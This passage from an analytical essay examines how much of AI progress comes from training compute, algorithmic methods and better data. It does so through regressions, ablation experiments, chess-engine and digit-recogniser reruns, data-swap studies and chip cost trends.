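Calculating such a share requires a starting point, because compute has no natural zero on a logarithmic scale. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if one counts compute from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than either model used. Counting from 10²¹ FLOP instead would give 62% for Llama 2 70B and 84% for GPT-4.5. As in the invented example, the share depends on the choice of contrast case, which is easy to overlook when reading only the percentage.

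The comparison between the two models avoids this problem, since each serves as the other's contrast case. GPT-4.5 scored 84.6% and Llama 2 70B 30.2%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. According to the compute figures in the dataset, GPT-4.5 used 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues divide the rise as follows, with small discrepancies from rounding:

- compute: +2.9
- shared progress: +0.7
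- developer: +0.3
- individual model: −1.3

Compute therefore accounts for more than the entire rise. The negative term means that GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for an OpenAI model with its compute, while Llama 2 70B did better than expected for a Meta model.

The same regression attributes most of the improvement in the best models to compute, but it attributes the reduction in compute needed for a fixed level of performance entirely to better methods. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% with 10^23.1 FLOP, and Nvidia's later Minitron 4B scored 18.0% with 10^21.4, a fiftieth as much. Compute contributes −1.4 to this comparison, and better methods make up the difference, with +0.7 from shared progress and +0.8 from the developer. Including small developers raises the reduction in compute to about 8,000-fold.

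### The compute figures behind the frontier result

The +2.9 depends on how much compute OpenAI used for GPT-4.5, which outsiders can only estimate. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. These figures imply 10^27.6 FLOP for GPT-4.5, or about 4 × 10²⁷, which is far above the figures in Epoch AI's data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes models released months after GPT-4.5, but the highest level of compute at which it had enough models to compare was about 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

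If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute's contribution would be 0.789 × (26.7 − 23.9), or +2.2, which is 87% of the rise rather than more than all of it. The two scores are unchanged, so the term for the individual model would go from −1.3 to −0.6 to offset the difference. Any overestimate of GPT-4.5's compute therefore makes compute look more important and GPT-4.5 look less efficient by the same amount.

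The slope, β_c, is also uncertain. It falls from 0.789 to 0.467 when Mertens and colleagues restrict the regression to the 61 larger models from major developers, which most closely resemble frontier models. The possible contributions of compute to the rise of 2.5 are then as follows.

| GPT-4.5's training compute | Slope from all models (0.789) | Slope from large models (0.467) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27.6 FLOP | +2.9 | +1.7 |
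| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | +2.2 | +1.3 |

The lowest value is probably too low, because errors in compute estimates tend to flatten a fitted line, and the estimates for large proprietary models are the least reliable. Compute is still the largest single term in all four cases, but the results don't support the claim that it accounts for the whole rise. With the flatter slope and the lower compute figure, shared progress and the developer together contribute +1.5, slightly more than compute.

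Mertens and colleagues also repeated their analysis without the 16 models that depend on LifeArchitect.ai. The best late model is then DeepSeek V3, with a score of 73.2%, and compute contributes +1.5. But their table for this check contains a mistake. It gives a total rise of +2.5, while its four terms add up to +1.2 and the two scores imply +1.8. The coefficients of the main regression suggest that the term for the individual model should be about −0.1, not −0.7, which would bring the sum to +1.8. If so, compute accounts for about four fifths of the rise.

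A more serious problem is the compute figure for DeepSeek V3, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters on each word fragment. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and 14.8 trillion word fragments of training text. Mertens and colleagues use the standard formula for training compute, which is six times the parameters times the word fragments. Their figure of 10^25.8 FLOP matches the result for all 671 billion parameters, but the active parameters give only about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly four times the training compute of Llama 2 70B. At the same slope, compute then contributes about +0.5 of the +1.8, and most of the rest comes from methods, including the mixture-of-experts design. This check therefore does not confirm that compute dominates at the frontier.

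Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no figures for inference compute, so the frontier in their data differs somewhat from the real one. They report that including these models makes progress at the frontier less dependent on compute, though compute remains the largest factor. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the capability of GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and that of o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, at 2.28. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The regression therefore ends, in March 2025, with non-reasoning models, which were no longer advancing the frontier.

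### How uncertain the slope is

Each compute factor is 10 raised to the coefficient for shared progress divided by the slope, so a modest change in slope can change the factor greatly. For the larger models from major developers, the coefficient is 0.799 and the slope is 0.467, so the factor is 10^(0.799/0.467), or about 51. For major developers' models of all sizes, the coefficient is 0.307 and the slope is 0.885, so the factor is only 2.2. The published factor of 7.5 lies between these two, and all three describe the same period of roughly twenty months.

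In 2025, Ho and colleagues tried to obtain a cleaner slope from families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data, so that differences within a family should reflect compute alone. Only three families were usable, all from Meta. Their average slope was 0.168 on the study's capability scale, and with this slope the quality of methods at the frontier improved by 0.297 a year. The annual gain is e^(0.297/0.168), which gives the sixfold central estimate. Other ways of estimating the slope give quite different rates from much the same data.

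| Source of the slope | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 4-fold |
| Llama family | 5-fold |
| Average of the three families | 6-fold |
| Llama 3.1 family | 20-fold |
| All models together, without release dates | 2.7-fold |
| All models together, with release dates | 20-fold |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low, because without release dates the slope also includes the effect of newer models' better methods. The estimate of 20 from all models, with release dates included, is unreliable because compute and release dates rise together closely. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

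They also compared individual models of similar capability, and found that compute requirements fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can be very inaccurate over short intervals. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that month to a full year would give a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million.

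More data of the same kind would not necessarily help, because laboratories choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the equation in the 2024 study of language models assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods in a given year. But some are ahead, and they probably know it from small experiments before they decide on the size of a large run. The regression doesn't measure this difference in quality, so the effects of the difference end up in the coefficients for compute or data.

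Whitfill shows that the error can go in either direction. Suppose the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data. Their models do well for both reasons, but the regression attributes the whole advantage to data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates algorithmic progress. Alternatively, a laboratory with better methods may not bother to collect as much data, because it can beat its rivals without it. Data then look less useful than they are, and algorithmic progress looks faster. In a simplified version with data as the only input, the estimated exponent in a large sample is

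β_estimated = β · (1 + Cov(ln D, ε) / V),

where ε is the unobserved quality of a laboratory's methods, Cov(ln D, ε) measures how far it varies together with the amount of data, and V is the variance in ln D that remains after removing its trend over time.

Whitfill ran simulations with the data sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He cautions that the exact values depend on how much he assumed quality varied between laboratories.

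The bias may be large in practice. Whitfill notes that experiments with fixed methods give an exponent for data of about 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated 0.04. Taken at face value, the difference means that the study overstated algorithmic progress about ninefold, though he calls this a first-pass estimate. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because by his formula a laboratory with ten times as much data as its contemporaries would then have to use each piece of data nearly eight times less effectively. Ho and colleagues had offered another explanation, that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the competing scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

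The developer terms in the regression on 809 models partly address this problem by removing any advantage that a company has in all its models throughout the period, but they don't remove the difference between one company's good and bad recipes. If developers give their largest budgets to the recipes that did best in small trials, which would be sensible, the slope includes some of the benefit of choosing good recipes. Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or methods at random. If such experiments aren't possible, researchers could look for events that changed laboratories' compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of their methods.

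### Which counterfactuals the estimates cover

If the slope does reflect the effect of compute, we can use the regression to estimate how a model would probably have scored if its developer had used the same methods with a different amount of compute. With the compute of Llama 2 70B, GPT-4.5 would have scored about 23% instead of 85%, or about 38% if its actual compute was the lower estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A model built with Meta's methods for Llama 2 70B would have scored 89% with the higher estimate of GPT-4.5's compute and 80% with the lower one. These are causal strengths as Northcott defines them, each with an explicit contrast case.

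The last two figures assume that methods from 2023 would have kept benefiting from compute at the same rate far beyond the scale at which anybody used them. The equation has no term for innovations whose benefits depend on scale. Mertens and colleagues did test whether the slope changed between periods. It rose from 0.64 to 0.80, as one would expect if newer methods made better use of large amounts of compute, but the increase was well within the statistical error.

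Even if the regression's coefficients are accurate for single models, they could understate what the industry would have lost if compute had stopped growing everywhere. The regression would predict that loss by lowering everyone's compute while holding shared progress at its actual level. But researchers also use compute to find and test new methods, so a halt would probably have slowed shared progress too.

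The developer terms are an equally poor guide to what would have happened without a particular laboratory. They compare companies at equal compute, but each laboratory chooses the size of its training budget, and this may be its most important decision. If OpenAI's main contribution was to spend more than anyone else on one model, that contribution appears in the regression as an effect of compute.

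The developer terms also capture only the advantages a company keeps to itself. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it was worth 7.2 times as much compute (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. By 2022 practically every developer of language models used it, so it gives Google no advantage in the data on 809 models, and Mertens and colleagues mention it as an example of shared progress. A laboratory can therefore change the whole field by publishing its best idea and still have a developer effect of zero. Yet a minor trick that a laboratory keeps secret counts fully towards its developer effect, even if a rival would have found it a month later. The data don't show how long others would have taken to invent the transformer, which one would need to know to measure how much Google's researchers mattered.

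## Experiments that rerun old methods and old hardware

A regression can only estimate how new methods would have performed on an old compute budget, but sometimes researchers can run the experiment. Old programs still exist, and a fast computer can imitate a slow one, so an experimenter can hold compute fixed and change the algorithm, or keep the algorithm and change the compute. Either experiment tests a combination of algorithm and compute that is missing from the historical record. It also avoids the selection problem that Whitfill describes, because the experimenter decides which method gets which budget. Almost all of these experiments are small, because retraining frontier models with obsolete methods is so expensive that nobody does it.

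### Chess programs and a digit recogniser

*Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) measures how little computing power a modern chess program needs to match Kasparov. Hippke limited how many positions the program Stockfish 8 could examine and had it play 10,000 matches against slower versions of itself and older programs. Its rating fell from about 3,400 Elo to Kasparov's 2,850 when the simulated machine ran at 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 100 MHz Intel 486 from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke estimates that the gain from better software was equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude in compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The simulation kept the program's memory the same throughout, which may overstate how well it would play on the oldest machines.

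The reverse experiment runs an old program on a new machine. Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, a good home processor became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish, but Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 to play equally well. Hardware therefore contributed three doublings and software five, which makes hardware's share 38% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

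The 8-fold speed-up raised the old program's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions is 379 points on a list that includes many rival programs, but 631 when versions of Stockfish play only each other, so compute closes either 50% or 30% of the gap. Hippke tested only fast games. An attempt to extend the comparison to the 1990s failed because Rebel 6, a leading program of its day, lost all 1,000 of its games, which shows that it is weaker but not by how much.

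Running a new program on an old machine can give a different estimate of software progress than running an old program on a new machine. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, proposed running both tests because programmers write for the machines of their own day. The first test measures the improvement that doesn't require a bigger computer. The second also measures how well the new program uses large amounts of compute, because the old program has to compete at a level it wasn't designed for. In Christiano's hypothetical example, the new program beats the old one with 1% of the old hardware, a 100-fold gain, while the old one would need 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up.

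Hippke's tests hint that chess programs are adapted to the hardware of their time. Programs that use neural networks, such as Leela Chess Zero, can beat classical ones on modern machines. But on a simulated Pentium from the 1990s, Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play equally well. Outside chess, *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, tested programs that determine whether a logical formula can be true. It compared old programs on new hardware with new programs on hardware twenty years older, and found that algorithms had contributed at least as much to progress as hardware.

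In 2022 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy ran a similar experiment by rebuilding a neural network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989 to read handwritten digits. It had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original images are apparently lost, so he used similar ones. His copy misread 4.09% of the test images, compared with 5.00% in the original paper.

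Karpathy then kept the network the same size and changed how it learned. A different measure of error and a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) lowered the error rate to 3.59%. Shifting the training images slightly at random lowered it to 2.19%. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a simpler type of artificial neuron together lowered it to 1.59%. He also tried a larger set of images, with the following error rates.

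| | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 images | 4.09% | 1.59% |
| 50,000 images | 2.74% | 1.25% |

The extra images removed 1.35 points of error with the old methods but only 0.34 with the new ones. The extra images and the new methods partly substitute for each other, presumably because both stop the network from merely memorising its training images. In the invented example, compute and algorithms reinforced each other.

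Karpathy did not hold compute entirely fixed. The modern methods needed nearly four times as much training, which would have taken almost twelve days in 1989 instead of three, and the run that used the old methods with more data went through about 30 times as many examples. He also ran out of improvements fairly soon. A transformer of the same size did worse than LeCun's design, and several other well-known innovations only matter in much larger networks. He concluded that a time traveller to 1989 would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

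### Removing improvements from a language model

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the same design to language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it performs. They took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

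| Newer component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | Adjusts the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | Tells the network where each word stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals within a layer | 1.17 |
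| Newer learning-rate schedule | Sets the size of each adjustment over time | under 1.05 |

If these gains were independent, the improvements to normalisation, position encoding, signal function and schedule would multiply to a combined gain of 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all four at once, they measured only 1.33. They also compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the older design that reads text one piece at a time while carrying a running memory. Multiplying the gains from all the changes gives 21.7, but they measured 7.9. When they read the gains off individual training curves instead of fitted lines, they got 2.7 and 5.9, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

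The paper explains the shortfall by analogy with a car. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Someone who swapped old parts into the modern car one at a time would therefore overestimate how much each part's improvement had contributed. In Northcott's terms, each ablation gives a causal strength against the modern background, and combined, these strengths can exceed the whole gain.

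The small models yield a total gain of only about 76-fold, even with generous allowances for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues did not test. These allowances, taken from other research, are a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into word fragments. The regression by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain, nearly 300 times as much.

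### An advantage that grows with compute

The missing gains might exist only in larger models. To find out, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from each loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is not fully predictable, and fitted

L − 1.9 = A / C^α,

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer gets more out of each increase in compute.

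To match the transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The transformer's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's, so it grows with the power 0.39. Every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9 at an easy target loss and 29 at a harder one, and is about 77 at 2017 budgets based on the fitted lines.

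The transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, but most of the later refinements don't seem to be. Restoring the four older components left the transformer's exponent almost unchanged at 0.089, and replacing the optimiser also had little effect on it. The benefits of these refinements are modest, but developers of any size get them.

The second scale-dependent innovation in the paper is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, the study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that the two should grow about equally. Later researchers attributed the 2020 result partly to the small models it used and to an incomplete count of their parameters.

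For this comparison, Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla law was true and calculated, without training any models, how much compute a developer would waste by following the 2020 rule. The factor is 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, and their formula gives about 18 at 10²⁴. They concede that nobody knows which rule many developers followed, so the calculation isn't evidence of what the change actually caused.

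### From 29 million parameters to 2023

To compare their results with the regression, Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023. The gains at that budget are listed below.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
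| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent innovations thus account for 88% of the gain. The total gain equals progress of about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, compared with 2.8-fold in the regression. This leaves a 6.5-fold gap between the two estimates.

The largest training runs in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 comes from extending two lines by five orders of magnitude. The lines fit the measured runs extremely well, but this doesn't show that they stay straight beyond those runs. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping both lines at their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. The experiment therefore cannot refute the figure of 22,000, which falls within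 its range of uncertainty. The finding that scale-dependent innovations supply most of the gain is more robust, since it held in every such variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

That share covers only the innovations they counted. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists many methods in recent Chinese models that the ablations left out, including a compressed form of the transformer's working memory and new ways to balance the load among experts. Most of these came into use after 2023, when the reconstruction ends, so they are better evidence about whether progress still depends on a few large steps than about whether it did before.

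The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's, but they found little earlier research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many researchers had spent years learning to scale transformers. Better settings could raise the LSTM's exponent and shrink the factor of 352. Similarly, researchers long thought plain gradient descent was much worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with the right settings.

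An even larger limitation is that the factor of 352 compares the transformer only with an unimproved single-layer LSTM. Nobody in 2023 would have used 10²² FLOP to train one. Without the transformer, researchers would have improved the LSTM or looked for another design, and someone else might have invented the transformer anyway. The field could therefore have lost far less than a factor of 352 if the transformer's inventors had done something else.

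### Efficiency relative to what

Scale-dependent innovations create a further problem, which Gundlach and colleagues call reference dependence. They imagine a developer that trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer each year with more compute but never changes its methods. Measured against an LSTM, the efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage increases with compute. But if the baseline is an ordinary "dense" transformer, which uses all of its parameters on every word fragment, their efficiency stays at twice the baseline's and the growth is zero.

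Both measurements are correct. The developer shows rapid algorithmic progress by the first measurement, even though it has had no new ideas. A forecaster who extended the 63% trend would be right about the comparison with LSTMs but could still see no improvement over the transformers already in use.

Scale-dependent innovations also affect the regressions on release year. Compute among notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so the benefits of such an innovation also grew steadily with time. An equation that assumes one efficiency factor for models of every size can then attribute those benefits to release year, which makes them look like the result of new ideas even when they came from running an old idea on more chips.

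The paper reports that algorithms improved efficiency by a total factor of about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The table below uses the published gains to fill in the four cells from the discussion of causal strength, with effective compute measured relative to the LSTM.

| Actual compute | LSTM | Methods of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²⁵ |

New methods produce a 20-fold gain on the small budget and a 3,360-fold gain on the large one. More compute produces a 1.3-million-fold gain with the old method and about a 220-million-fold gain with the new. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 63% of the total gain if it is added first and 87% if it is added last. A Shapley decomposition, which averages the two orders, would give 75%. The order matters even on a logarithmic scale because the transformer's benefit depends on compute. One can therefore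 say how much a developer would lose by keeping only compute or only the new methods, but there is no definite way to divide the part of the gain that requires both.

Published ideas gave small developers a 20-fold gain in about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to hardware over ten years under Moore's law, the long-running trend towards denser chips. The same ideas gave companies that could afford ever larger runs a gain in the thousands. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of ideas whose value grows with scale as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would fail unless they also limited compute. If the transformer was typical, old ideas would have kept becoming more valuable as clusters grew, even if new ideas had stopped.

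### Innovations that work at any size

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that a freeze on compute would not bring progress close to a halt, because not all innovations depend on scale. They separate "compute-dependent" innovations, whose main benefits appear at large scale, from "compute-independent" ones, which help about equally at all scales. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture-of-experts designs, both compute-dependent. Their estimates for rotary position encoding and layer normalisation, which they class as compute-independent, are only about 1.7 times each.

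They then trained language models of two sizes for 50,000 steps each and measured how soon each variant reached the loss of an unmodified model.

| Innovation | Class | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |
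| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |

A transformer uses attention to relate each word to the others. The last two innovations reduce the computing resources it needs, and FlashAttention organises the calculation better on the chip without reducing the number of operations. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the results fit their classification. The two compute-dependent innovations did improve with model size, but only from harmful to roughly neutral. The gain from the supposedly compute-independent package fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size, which fits poorly with the expectation that these innovations help equally at every size. Training also stopped far short of convergence at both sizes, so some of the change may reflect how far each model had got.

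The argument for compute dependence rests mainly on the transformer's replacement of earlier designs and on mixture-of-experts, and the experiments include neither. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* includes the objection that the three largest advances in the study were all first developed at tiny scale. An innovation may therefore need a lot of compute to produce its gains but not to be discovered.

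Better evidence for progress on a fixed budget comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the shortest time. According to METR (2026), the record improved 31-fold between May 2024 and March 2026, much more than the ablations found at small scale. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to ideas that contestants imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. But the contest measures training time, so the gain includes better use of the chip as well as fewer operations. Most of the early records also came from catching up with frontier research, so the 31-fold gain does not measure how fast people without large computers produce new ideas.

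### Swapping the data

The ablations by Gundlach and colleagues all used the same training text, because losses measured on different collections of text can't be compared. To compare models trained on different text, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. They chose a public model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using combinations of the two, with budgets of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

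The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest text collection, OpenWebText, contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger sample of the web, filtered by a program that predicts which text will improve a model. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the old text with the new gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the old recipe with the new gave 3.7. The usual definition of algorithmic progress includes data, so the finding is about what that progress consists of and is not a reason to attribute less progress to algorithms and more to compute.

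Patel and Han's compute multipliers suggest that the gains from the new data and the new recipe overlap, although they consider the two mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variance in their grid of scores. If the gains were independent, the factor of 12.0 from data and the factor of 3.7 from the recipe would multiply to about 44, but the reported joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only 15 over six years. The new recipe therefore adds a factor of just 1.25 once the new data are in place, while the new data add a factor of about 4 to the new recipe. Data remain the larger factor in both cases, but as in the ablations, the separate gains overstate the combined effect.

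The results are also noisy. Patel and Han trained only one model for each cell of the full grid and tuned little besides the learning rate, so they expect the uncertainty about the recipes to exceed their error bars. The Pile, a later collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText, probably because knowledge of ordinary English web pages helps on the tests.

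They do not conclude that work on models was unimportant. Much of it made large training runs possible by keeping calculations stable or preventing memory from running out, and a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP is too small to need that. Careful filtering may also matter less for a large model, which can learn from mediocre text too. Both points suggest that the 12.0 and the 3.7 overstate the relative importance of data at the frontier.

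The choice of test matters more here than in the other experiments. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, with the later Qwen3, whose developers used vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 would probably beat Qwen3 on a test about obscure internet forum posts from 2008, but nobody sets such a test. Part of the gain from better data therefore comes from teaching models what people choose to measure.

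A 12-fold gain from data could more than fill the 6.5-fold gap between the reconstructed 3,360 and the regression's 22,000. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent innovations may explain most of what earlier studies attributed to a stream of new algorithms. But the experiments cover different years and measure different outcomes, and separate gains have repeatedly failed to multiply when combined. Neither experiment includes reasoning models, which have been the most capable models since late 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, though these models use much more compute for every answer.

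## What the compute trend is made of

Researchers can change training compute in an experiment, but in the industry someone has to pay for the chips and decide how long to run them. When researchers use a regression or retrained models to attribute progress to compute, the cause could be cheaper chips or decisions to approve larger budgets, so both sides of the dispute can cite the same estimate.

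### Chips, budgets and months

A model's training compute is a product:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × training time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. Epoch AI fitted a growth rate to each of the other three factors, using frontier models from 2018 onwards. The last column below gives each factor's share of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

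| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2. The gap arises because the data on each factor cover different models. Utilisation seems to rise by about 10% a year, but only 22 models had an estimate, so Epoch AI left it out. The overall growth rate also depends on which models one counts. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates 5-fold growth a year, with a 90% interval from 4 to 6.

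Nearly three quarters of the growth in compute comes from using more chips and running them longer, both of which developers have to pay for. The rest comes from faster chips, which also cost more. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, but at about 5.5 times the price after inflation, so a fixed sum buys only about 37 times as much performance. Estimating what would have happened with flat budgets therefore requires performance per dollar.

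Epoch AI estimates that average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the cost of training at 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the 5-fold growth in training compute. The calculation doesn't need a separate term for training time, because a thousand chips for six months cost about as much as two thousand for three.

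If budgets had stayed flat, training compute would have grown about 1.49-fold a year instead of 5-fold. That is a quarter of the actual growth on a logarithmic scale, or between a sixth and a little over a third allowing for both intervals. Developers would have needed about four years to increase compute as much as they did in one.

OpenAI used about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020, and xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025, about 1,600 times as much. If the 49% rate also held before 2023, cheaper chips account for a factor of about 8 and larger budgets for a factor of about 210. GPT-3's budget would then have bought 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2025, slightly less than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

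The 49% measures theoretical peak performance and excludes the gains from using shorter numbers, which let a chip perform more operations per second. Flat budgets would also have affected the chips. In *GATE*, hardware improves through investment in research, and a chip industry with far smaller sales would presumably have invested less. But Nvidia earns a high margin on its chips and might have cut prices if demand had been weak. Over several years, the lower investment would probably have mattered more than the price cuts, since a company can give up its margin only once.

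Longer runs can't drive growth indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow only as fast as the computing power that developers put into each run, about 2.4-fold a year, which is barely faster than the 2.3-fold annual growth in the world's stock of Nvidia computing power. Developers could outpace the stock for a while by taking a larger share of it, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

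### Where the cheaper chips came from

Moore's law was partly a plan, even though hardware looks like the part of the compute trend that depended least on anyone's decisions. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that listed what each part of the manufacturing process had to achieve, and by when, to keep up the pace.

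A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software at the same time, and a supplier that is ready two years early earns nothing for it. A shared target date solves this problem. It also gives each chipmaker a reason to fear falling behind, because it expects its rivals to meet the target. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described such technological trajectories as self-fulfilling prophecies. Progress still depended on what was physically possible, and the industry ended its international roadmap in 2016, after progress had become slower and more expensive.

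Neural networks also benefited from chips developed for another market. Companies designed graphics processing units (GPUs) mainly for video games, where a computer has to perform the same simple arithmetic on many points of an image at once. Training a neural network requires much the same kind of arithmetic. AlexNet, the breakthrough network of 2012, ran on two graphics cards made for gamers. "The Hardware Lottery", a 2020 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

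Hooker's argument weakens both explanations of AI progress. No AI laboratory chose to make GPUs cheap, so a history that covers only the laboratories would leave out one of the main reasons they succeeded. But a general trend in computing power doesn't explain their success either, because the same progress in chips could have favoured another kind of program. If video games had needed a different kind of arithmetic, suitable hardware for neural networks might have arrived years later.

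Today chip development also depends on AI, since chipmakers design their products for it. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most new spending. Growth in any one year therefore depends heavily on when one company ships its next product, though it looks steady over a decade. A laboratory considering its own budget can still take chip prices largely as given, so they are part of the background in Northcott's formula.

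### GPT-5 and the largest runs

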